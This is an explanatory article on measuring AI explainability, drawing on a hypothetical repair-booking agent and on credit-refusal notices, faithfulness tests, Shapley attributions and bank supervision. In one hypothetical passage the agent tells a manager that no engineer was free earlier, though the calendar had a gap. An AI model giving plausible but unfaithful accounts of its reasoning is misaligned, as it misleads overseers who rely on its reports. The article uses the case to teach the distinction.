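# Measuring How Explainable an AI Agent Is

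## What is being measured, and for whom

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand. Most of its methods were developed for models that take one input and return one prediction, such as a credit score or a label for an image. An AI agent instead pursues a goal over several steps by observing, deciding and acting, often through tools such as a database or a calendar, and what it does at each step depends on the result of the step before. Buyers, regulators and the people affected by an agent's actions all have reasons to ask how explainable it is, but there is no accepted measure, partly because they are not all asking about the same thing.

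In an invented example, a housing association uses an agent to handle repair requests. A tenant writes that her boiler has failed and that her 81-year-old mother lives with her. The agent reads the message, looks up the tenancy record, sends a few details to a tool that scores urgency, checks the engineers' calendar and books a visit for nine days later.

The tenant wants to know why she has to wait and what would get her an earlier visit. The repairs manager, who is the agent's user, has forty bookings to approve before lunch and wants to know whether this one is sound. The agent's developer wants to find the step that went wrong, if any did. A week later the mother is in hospital, and an investigator wants to know what information the agent had and whether other households have waited for the same reason.

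The fault is small. The agent filled in the scoring tool's form from the tenancy record, which is three years old and lists one adult, instead of from the message. The tool therefore never received the mother's age, and the score came out too low for a next-day visit.

Many automated systems don't need to explain their decisions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the examples of postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either mistakes have minor consequences or long use has shown that the system works. They argue that people need explanations when the problem statement is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out some of what the system should do. This was true of the repair agent, because nobody had thought to specify that a new message should take precedence over an old record.

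### Transparent, explainable, faithful, plausible

Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its workings is available to a given audience. The housing association could give all four people the agent's execution trace, which logs its actions, tool calls, tool results and intermediate messages. The developer might find the fault in minutes, while the tenant would probably learn nothing from the same file. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing language models, describes transparency as a relation between information and its audience, because an output that is clear to a machine-learning engineer can be opaque to the compliance officer who has to certify it.

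Explainability is the extent to which anyone can account for a system's behaviour in terms its audience can understand and use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses slightly different definitions, in which transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" and interpretability covers "why". Researchers often use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and "explainability" can cover both.

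Now suppose the manager asks the agent for its reason, and the agent replies that no engineer was free any earlier. Managers hear this every day, and it sounds right. But the calendar had a gap the next morning, which the agent passed over because of the low score. The explanation is plausible but not faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. They think conflating the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but false.

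A faithful explanation can also look wrong. In the tenant's case, the faithful explanation would give "one adult in the household" as a reason, which would look like a mistake to anyone who had read the tenant's message. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model works, so they can only judge whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model does.

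In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. Sun concludes that no single metric or form of explanation is enough for every task.

### How deep an explanation has to go

Explanation depth is how much an explanation must say about causes, how detailed it must be, and how much questioning it must be able to answer to suit its recipient's task. At least four aspects of depth can vary separately, although the phrase suggests a single scale from shallow to deep.

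Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global one covers the system's general behavior. For agents, "local" is ambiguous because it could mean one step or a whole run of many steps. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) provides both a short account of each step and a summary of the run. Neither is enough on its own for the investigator, because she also has to ask about other tenants.

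The right amount of detail also depends on who the explanation is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim point to how much time a person can spend and what that person already knows. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has to understand the explanation quickly, so more detail can make it worse for that purpose, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on it.

Explanations also differ in the questions they answer. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a design study, matched explanation methods to questions in an "XAI question bank". *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists the bank's nine categories, which include why, why not and what if. For the repair booking, the answer to "why" is that the urgency score was 40. The answer to "Why not tomorrow?" is that a next-day visit requires a score of 60. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable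 AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) calls this kind of explanation contrastive, since it accounts for the gap between what the system did and what the user expected. Answering "What if the form had included my mother?" requires rerunning the system with a changed input. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) links these questions to situations. People ask "why not" when a result surprises them, and "how to be that" when they are looking for a remedy.

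The last is access to evidence, or whether the recipient has anything to check the explanation against. In the method of Vineis and colleagues, every statement that the agent has settled a requirement must point to the place in the trace that supports it, or the requirement stays open. Some agents also expose a chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer or action. Monitorability, or how much an observer can detect from such material, is a separate question.

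The four people in the repair case need quite different mixtures:

| Audience | Question | Scope | Detail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Why not sooner, and what would change it? | This booking | A sentence or two | The household details the agent used |
| Repairs manager | Should I approve this? | This booking | Readable in seconds | The message beside the form |
| Developer | Which step failed? | One step within the run | Every tool input and result | The full trace |
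| Investigator | What did the agent have, and has it happened before? | This run, then the whole system | A complete, timed sequence | The trace, past runs and the original records |

The tenant needs very few words. But unless she can see that the record lists one adult, she has no way to correct it.

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution is an explanation that scores each input's influence on an output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from twelve computer-science conferences and found that this was the most common type of explanation. One widely used way to compute the scores is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

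Suppose the urgency tool uses only two features: whether the heating is out, and whether anyone over 75 lives in the flat. It gives 10 points when neither is true, 40 for a heating failure alone, 20 for an elderly resident alone and 80 for both. In a flat where both are true, how much of the 70 points above the baseline belongs to each? If the heating failure comes first, it adds 30 points (from 10 to 40). If it comes second, it adds 60 (from 20 to 80). Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

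½ × (30 + 60) = 45

The elderly resident adds 10 or 40, depending on the order, which averages to 25. The two features' averages sum to 70, as they should. With more features, the method averages over every possible order. The number of orders grows very quickly, so software usually estimates the result.

An elderly resident in a warm flat adds only 10 points. Most of the 25 points given to that factor come from the combination with a broken boiler, which a reader couldn't work out from "heating 45, elderly resident 25". Sun notes that scores for single items miss interactions of this kind, and describes attributions for pairs and groups that try to capture them.

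A bigger problem for agents is that attribution explains a tool's output but not the steps that led to its input. In the tenant's actual case, the tool received a heating failure and no elderly resident, so it returned 40, and attribution correctly assigns all 30 points above the baseline to the heating. That doesn't help anyone find out why the mother was missing from the form, because she was left out a step earlier. *From Features to Actions* (2026) reports more generally that attribution could not reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run.

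### With people or without

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three kinds, and their scheme has become the standard one.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, repairs managers would review bookings with and without the agent's explanations, and the experimenters would count how many bad bookings the managers caught each way. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a baseline showing how much explanations written by another person would help. This evidence is the most direct available and the hardest to get, since it takes experts' time and careful experimental design.

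Human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might read the details of a household and an explanation, then predict whether the agent will book a next-day visit. Their accuracy measures simulatability, a person's ability to predict what the system will do when given an explanation. Lay volunteers are cheaper than professionals and easier to find, but the test loses some of its resemblance to the real job, which can involve forty bookings in a morning.

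Functionally grounded evaluation needs no human participants. A program might blank out the feature with the highest attribution and check that the score changes, or count the words in the explanation. Such tests cost little and can run on thousands of explanations overnight. But they measure a proxy, and someone has to have shown that it tracks what people get out of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these tests most appropriate when human experiments have already validated the class of model, when a method is too immature for human trials, or when such trials would be unethical.

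Ranking these evaluations with the real task at the top is about right for measuring usefulness, but not faithfulness, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system explains its answers by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions. The system would do well in a trial with real users, even though its highlights bear no relation to how the model reached its answers.

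### Hundreds of metrics, few tests on people

Researchers have proposed hundreds of functional tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, counted more than 400 metrics, and sorted them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups bear directly on faithfulness. Only two are known to have been used on explanations in natural language, which is how a language-model agent would normally explain itself to a user, though the reviewers think another fifteen could be adapted. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) documents a 2025 seminar where the philosopher Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties, including many overlaps and synonyms.

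Nauta and colleagues reduced the literature to twelve properties, called the "Co-12" because each name begins with "Co". They include correctness, which is their word for faithfulness and means "nothing but the truth", and completeness, which means the whole truth. The explanation "You are waiting nine days because your request scored 40" is correct but far from complete, because it leaves out the stale record behind the score. Continuity means that similar cases get similar explanations. It is missing if two tenants send almost the same message and get the same date for the same reason, but one explanation cites urgency and the other the calendar. Compactness concerns the size of the explanation.

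An explanation can easily score high on some of these by neglecting the rest. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights an entire image. It includes everything the model relied on but helps no one.

Researchers have been slow to test their explanations. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few convincing-looking examples. About 58% reported a quantitative test, most of them of just one or two properties. One of the two most popular properties was coherence, which is another name for plausibility. About 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those involved experts in the relevant field, or roughly one paper in twenty overall.

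In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure. They found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. This is probably an undercount, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and missed papers that didn't mention their study there. Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves, and the top conferences they covered may also be better than average. By either count, only a minority of papers include a human study, and the studies are uneven. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable.

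### What a measure needs

A measure of explainability needs a defined target. Speith distinguishes between understanding an explanation, understanding the output, and understanding the model. The tenant may fully understand "your request scored 40" and have no idea how the tool arrives at a score. Stumpf and colleagues separate perceived understanding from actual understanding. A questionnaire with items like "I understand how the model works" can capture perceived understanding, but a study that reports the answers as actual understanding has only measured people's confidence. Measuring actual understanding requires checking what the person knows.

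A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning that repeating it under the same conditions should give about the same result. This is a problem when researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs or explanations in place of a person. Lucas and colleagues cite work that found a bias of 5 to 15 percentage points towards answers in a particular position, so swapping the order of two explanations can change which one the judge prefers. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal this bias.

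Finally, a measure has to be valid for the use people make of it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, borrows the concept of construct validity from measurement science, which is whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. The international standard that NIST quotes ties validation to "a specific intended use", and the repair agent shows why that matters. Blanking out the heating failure lowers the urgency score from 40 to 10, as the attribution implies. This is decent evidence for a developer who wants to know whether the attribution is faithful to the scoring tool. But the attribution would have passed the same test on the day the agent left the mother off the form, so the test is not evidence that the form was complete.

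The manager has to decide which bookings to overrule, so he needs a measure of appropriate reliance, meaning how often he accepts the agent's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. He would also need to know what rate is good enough, but Dembinsky and colleagues found that few of the metrics they collected come with a threshold for a good explanation.

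## A refused loan: are the stated reasons the real ones?

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card, a model scores her application, and the bank refuses her. With a credit model, unlike an agent, there is no series of steps to reconstruct, so if it is possible at all to measure whether an explanation is faithful, it should be possible here. Lenders also have a strong reason to try, because US law has required them to explain refusals since the 1970s.

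### What the applicant is owed

A US lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation, and its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

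The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" and leave her to work out that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough. But it can't write only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. In *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the trade association America's Credit Unions passes this rule on to its members. So the explanation has to be faithful, but it can be very short and doesn't have to be plausible. If the model scored the age of her car, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with credit.

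The CFPB also says that if a scoring model passes an application and a loan officer then refuses it, the stated reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors.

In a circular it has since withdrawn, the CFPB said these notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders account for their decisions, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. The first purpose clearly depends on faithfulness, since the notices would not deter a lender that could give any innocuous reason. The second requires reasons that are useful to the applicant as well as faithful.

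A lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate reasons for refusing a loan, but it now has less official guidance on how to produce them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the notice duty applies to complex algorithms, then withdrew both in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026 a final rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", which had let people challenge a lending practice for its results without showing intent, but the rule left the notice requirements in place.

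In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the assessment and how the company used them, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. Regulation B doesn't require this kind of "what if" explanation.

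Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers several kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements are in a different chapter from Article 86.

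### Three tests of the same explanation

All of these rules assume that someone can tell an accurate reason from an inaccurate one. Researchers have proposed many tests for this, and Shanklin and colleagues start with three common ones. In each, s(x) is the score the model gives to an application x, and a higher score means stronger support for refusal. An explanation can be a feature attribution φ, which assigns a number to each feature, or a set R of named features. To "remove" a feature, the tester replaces its value with a reference value, such as one from an approved applicant.

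Infidelity tests whether the attribution predicts how the score changes. The tester alters the application by some amount I, compares the predicted change with the real one, squares the error and averages over many alterations:

INFD = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Sufficiency tests whether the named features can support the decision on their own. The tester keeps them and removes everything else:

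SUFF = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depends on the named features. The tester removes them and keeps everything else:

COMP = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness all count as faithful. (A low sufficiency number is good because it means the score hardly dropped.)

Now suppose an applicant has a bankruptcy and a recent missed payment. The model gives a score of 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if neither is. The bank gives only the missed payment as its reason. If the tester keeps only the missed payment, the score stays at 0.9. Sufficiency is therefore 0, which is perfect, because the missed payment was enough for a refusal. If the tester removes only the missed payment, the bankruptcy keeps the score at 0.9. Comprehensiveness is therefore also 0, which is the worst result here, because the bank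 would have refused the loan anyway.

An explanation in which neither the bankruptcy nor the missed payment mattered can pass the infidelity test perfectly. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the score never changes, so the attribution with the lowest infidelity assigns zero to both features.

This example shows one explanation passing one test and failing another. Shanklin and colleagues go further and construct a case where the tests put the same explanations in different orders. Their model has four features and gives the full application a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three explanations each attribute the score differently, and each names its two highest features:

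| Explanation | Attribution | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one test. B is best on sufficiency, because its features alone give a score of 7, compared with 6 for C's. C is best on comprehensiveness, because removing its features lowers the score to 1, while removing B's lowers it only to 5. A has zero infidelity because it matches the single-feature drops exactly, but it is the worst of the three on the other two tests.

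The example proves that such reversals can happen, but it isn't evidence of how often they do. Its model isn't especially odd, because adding a feature never lowers the score, which is what a lender would want when the features are bad signs.

### What exactly does a reason claim?

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to choices that each test makes before anyone runs it. They write the tests in a common form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

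Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which altered applications ω to compare with the original. The rule ℓ determines what counts as a good result in each comparison, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number. Sufficiency needs only one comparison, and its ℓ is the altered application's score minus the original's. Infidelity draws many comparisons and averages their squared errors. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

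They argue that the tests measure different quantities, rather than the same one with varying amounts of error. An explanation such as "missed payment" could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment or that the missed payment was enough to cause it. Both are claims about the model, and in the bankruptcy example one is true and the other false. Until someone decides which claim is meant, no single fact determines whether a test's result is correct.

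This seems correct for the tests they cover, although some of what those tests have in common comes from how they were chosen. Their form only allows tests that change the application and watch the score, which excludes methods that change the model, such as retraining it without a feature. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation has to match the model's internal computation wouldn't accept any of the eight tests. But the score is what counted against a refused applicant, so a test based on it is a reasonable place to start.

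### How a bank could choose the reasons

A bank also needs a way to produce reasons. Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a complete procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for it. They demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model was a neural network with ten inputs, constrained so that signs of trouble such as extra missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. In the demonstration, the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25%.

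The procedure groups related features, which avoids scoring applicants who could not exist. Nair and colleagues reduced the ten inputs to five groups: balances, length of credit history, utilisation (the share of available credit in use), late payments, and inquiries (lenders' requests to see someone's credit file). *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of a card's limit, balance and utilisation. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone produces a record that nobody could have.

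The bank then picks an approved profile to compare with the refused applicant. In the demonstration, this is an artificial customer at the 75th percentile of every feature, with a predicted default risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant has a predicted risk of 29.4%. The procedure converts each risk p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because credit models usually add up evidence on that scale. The approved profile is at −4.12 and the applicant at −0.88, so the gap to explain is 3.24.

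To divide the gap, the procedure uses Baseline Shapley. This is the Shapley value from the boiler example, with one extra rule, which is that an "absent" feature takes its value from the approved profile. The computer starts with that profile and switches the groups over to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order. With only two groups, the first group's share would be:

½ × {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}

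where f is the log-odds, D marks the declined applicant's values and A the approved profile's. Five groups require 2⁵ = 32 scores, while ten separate features would require 1,024.

Finally, the bank gives the groups with the largest shares as its reasons. For this applicant, those are length of credit history, which accounts for 59.4% of the gap, and inquiries, which account for 36.2%. Late payments contribute nothing because she has none.

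Grouping also helps the reader. For a second applicant, with a default risk of 85.8%, late payments make up 75.7% of the gap and length of credit history 30.2%, while the applicant's balances count slightly in their favour. Without grouping, three of the four largest shares would be different measures of late payment, so a notice listing four reasons would have repeated the same problem three times.

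However, Sudjianto and Burakov point out that with grouping, a lender can't tell from a large share for "revolving credit" whether to write that the balance was too high, the limit too low or the utilisation too high.

### Compared with whom?

The shares depend on the approved profile. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that none is free of such assumptions. Under Regulation B, lenders may, for example, compare each of the applicant's factor scores with the average among all applicants, or with the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval.

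Besides a high percentile or the median, Nair and colleagues consider having the bank use the nearest point at which the model would have approved this applicant, which would show her the smallest changes she needs to make. The bank could also limit the search to things she can change. But the model's boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, and a profile that differs for every applicant is harder to explain to customers.

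Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with a profile close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application it might have approved, and to help the applicant see where she fell short. The 75th-percentile profile is a poor choice for this because its default risk of 1.6% is far below the 25% cutoff. Comparing her with it shows how she differs from a very safe customer rather than why she was refused.

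Comparing refused applicants with people near the threshold still leaves open which of those people to choose. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested two ways of choosing them in five simulated populations of 300,000 credit records. They refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and examined 400 refusals from each population. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for being most similar to the applicant according to the model's decision trees.

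Changing the comparison group altered the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov also knew the true formula for default risk. Replacing the model with this formula, while keeping the same comparison group, altered the leading reason for only about 7%. In this experiment, the leading reason depended far more on the choice of comparison group than on the model's errors.

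One applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Nearly half of the randomly chosen group had no late payments, and its members also used an average of 53% of their credit limits. In the comparison with this group, late payments contributed 1.87 to a total gap of 1.76, and revolving credit contributed −0.07. The late-payment figure exceeds the total because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the more similar group also had a late payment, but they used an average of only 27% of their credit limits. In the comparison with that group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61.

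So the bank could tell this person that the main problem was late payments or that it was credit use. Both explanations would follow from the same model, refusal and Shapley formula, and the calculation doesn't show which group is the right one. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, so it isn't typical.

The same applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years. In the comparison with the randomly chosen group, the age of the credit file had the second-largest share against the applicant, 0.40. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulated world so that, for people with high utilisation, a younger file meant lower risk. "Length of credit history" would therefore have been a faithful reason, but anyone with such a long history would probably have taken it for a mistake.

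### When two factors share the blame

Shapley values also divide effects that two factors produce only in combination, and this can change which reasons appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The total gap is 9.5.

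If the computer switches credit history over first, it adds nothing, because utilisation still has its approved value. If it switches history over second, it adds 4. The average is 2, and the same goes for utilisation. If the bank gives two reasons, they will be late payments and inquiries:

| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Drop in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
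| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

But correcting utilisation alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, she would have no particular reason to check it.

The three tests don't resolve this. Removing late payments and inquiries together lowers the score by 5.5, but removing late payments and utilisation lowers it by 7, so the second pair scores best on comprehensiveness. The bank's choice scores best on sufficiency, because late payments and inquiries alone keep 5.5 of the 9.5 points, more than any other pair. If the applicant is 6 points over the cutoff, she could fix both problems in the notice and still be refused, while fixing late payments and utilisation would have got her the card.

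There is still a good case for dividing the joint effect. If credit history and utilisation each received the full 4 points, the shares would add up to 13.5, which is more than the actual gap. Ranking factors by what happens when the applicant corrects one alone can also give badly wrong results. If a 4-point penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. Neither factor would then be assigned any of the penalty, even though together they lower her score by 4 points. Shapley values assign 2 points to each, which is much more sensible.

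The case against the Wells Fargo ranking is that dividing a joint effect can push the most useful reason off the applicant's notice. The notice is a short list, meant partly to help her find mistakes and improve her position. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to report how much each factor counted, so she never sees shares that add up to the total. Shanklin and colleagues think this argument weighs against the ranking but doesn't supply a rule to replace it, because of cases like the either-or penalty.

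They also show that the ranking corresponds to a faithfulness test of its own. The test replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with approved values and measures how closely the drop in the applicant's score correlates with the fraction of the named reasons that were replaced. With the right weights on the groups, the notice that does best on this test is always the one the procedure would choose. A lender couldn't offer a high result on the test as evidence that its reasons were right, since the procedure would get one automatically.

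The bank could at least find out when the problem arises. The 32 scores that Baseline Shapley needs for five groups already include the five in which only one group has changed. The bank could compare those five with the shares, without computing any more scores, to find the applicants for whom the two rankings differ, though someone would still have to decide what to tell them.

### Testing the tools on the market

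Many lenders buy explanation software instead of writing their own. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB reminded them to validate the accuracy of their methods but didn't specify how. The most relevant public tests date from 2023. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran them with two Stanford professors, and *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the results.

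Seven companies took part in FinRegLab's study, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023): Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran free tools, including SHAP, a popular package for estimating Shapley values. They built four credit card models using real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. These ranged from a logistic regression with just over forty features to a neural network with several hundred. Four companies also contributed their own models.

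For refusals, Blattner and Spiess tested fidelity, their word for faithfulness, in two ways. In the first test, which is similar to sufficiency, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the features a tool had picked out, and checked whether the model tended to refuse them too. In the second, which is similar to comprehensiveness, they changed those features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. As baselines, they repeated both tests with features chosen at random and with features closely correlated with the tool's choices.

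Some tools did well on both checks, even with complex models, but others did no better than picking features at random. A lender using one of the latter would give applicants reasons with no demonstrated connection to its decisions. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models, so the choice of tool matters most for lenders with the most complex models.

The tools with high fidelity also mostly agreed with one another once Blattner and Spiess treated related features as one family. A simple model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex model has separate ones for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, so two tools could appear to disagree because they picked different ones. Grouping these features removed most of the disagreements, which supports the grouping step in the Wells Fargo procedure.

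The third measure was usability, which for refusals meant whether the reasons gave the applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year. Even the best tools fell short, because changing a few features on their own was unlikely to overturn a refusal, although changing broader groups of related features could. A notice can therefore pass a test of faithfulness without giving the applicant enough to act on.

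These tests are more than three years old, and they have limits that Blattner and Spiess acknowledge. With real data, nobody knows the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers could show that a tool beat random choice but not that it found the most important features. Their models hadn't gone through the repeated testing and revision that a lender would give its own. The researchers also kept the results anonymous, so a lender can't use them to choose a supplier. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation avoids the first problem because they wrote the risk formula themselves, but it includes no commercial tools. A bank's supervisor would have further questions about the same model, including how it behaves when the economy changes.

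The researchers also couldn't check how lenders turn a tool's output into the reasons in an applicant's letter, because the data provider had masked some of the feature names. Few of the companies offered that service anyway. Hundreds or thousands of features can be reduced to four phrases in the letter. Lenders often use the sample phrases in Regulation B or similarly broad ones, partly to avoid trouble with regulators and partly to avoid revealing how they lend.

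Suppose a lender refuses a loan because its records list the applicant as having started her job last month, when she has worked there for six years. A tool correctly traces the refusal to that record, and the letter gives the reason as "length of employment". From that phrase she can work out which detail to check, but not that the lender believed she had just started. As in the boiler case, the reason would still be faithful to the model, because the model used the recorded start date.

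## The bank's supervisor: how much explanation each use requires

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to notice when they go wrong, and how much harm the models could do before the bank notices. They rarely need to know why the bank refused a particular woman a credit card.

A bank might use three AI systems. An internal chatbot answers staff questions about the bank's procedures. A credit model scores card applications. A third model estimates how likely borrowers are to default, and the bank uses these estimates to calculate its regulatory capital, the minimum it must hold of its own funds to absorb losses. If the chatbot gets a procedure wrong, a clerk can look it up. If the credit model is wrong, the bank may turn away thousands of good customers or lend to people who can't repay. If the capital model is too optimistic, the bank looks safer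 than it is, and nobody may find out until a recession.

### Stakes and readers

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, propose that supervisors require more explanation for riskier uses. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), a body in Basel that supports financial supervisors worldwide. They think the highest standards should typically apply to decisions that a firm will probably have to explain to outsiders, and to uses where a wrong output could have very serious consequences.

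The chatbot fits neither description. A link to the relevant page of the procedures manual is probably enough explanation, because the clerk can check the answer without knowing how the model produced it. The credit model fits the first description, and the capital model fits both.

The explanation also has to suit its reader. A refused applicant needs a local explanation of her own case, while validators and supervisors mostly need a global one. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) took a similar position in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, the IAIS wants insurers to tailor both the level and the depth of an explanation, with more technical information for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. (IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems, goes further and defines levels for each audience.)

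In one of the IAIS's examples, an insurer tells a driver that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her type of vehicle and 20% on where she lives. That explanation may satisfy the driver, but it doesn't help a supervisor who suspects that the insurer is charging too little for some kinds of risk. That pattern only appears across many policies, so the supervisor would have to analyze them together even if each one came with an explanation.

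### Where model-risk rules already imply explanation

Model risk is the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong, or from using a sound model for the wrong purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US on managing this risk. Only a couple explicitly mentioned explainability, but a bank would struggle to follow most of them without it.

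Under these guidelines, the bank's directors should understand the capital model well enough to challenge it. Its developers should document its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Validators who didn't build the model should judge whether it is conceptually sound, meaning that its design makes sense, which is separate from whether its past predictions were right. The US guidance of 2011 also said that business staff should be able to question the model's assumptions when an output looks odd. If the model is a large neural network, the developers can describe its structure and training data, but they may not be able to explain its logic well enough for a director to challenge it.

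Some rules for capital models go further and require results to be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch regulators have pointed out that an AI model can fail this requirement even when it estimates credit exposure more accurately than a traditional model.

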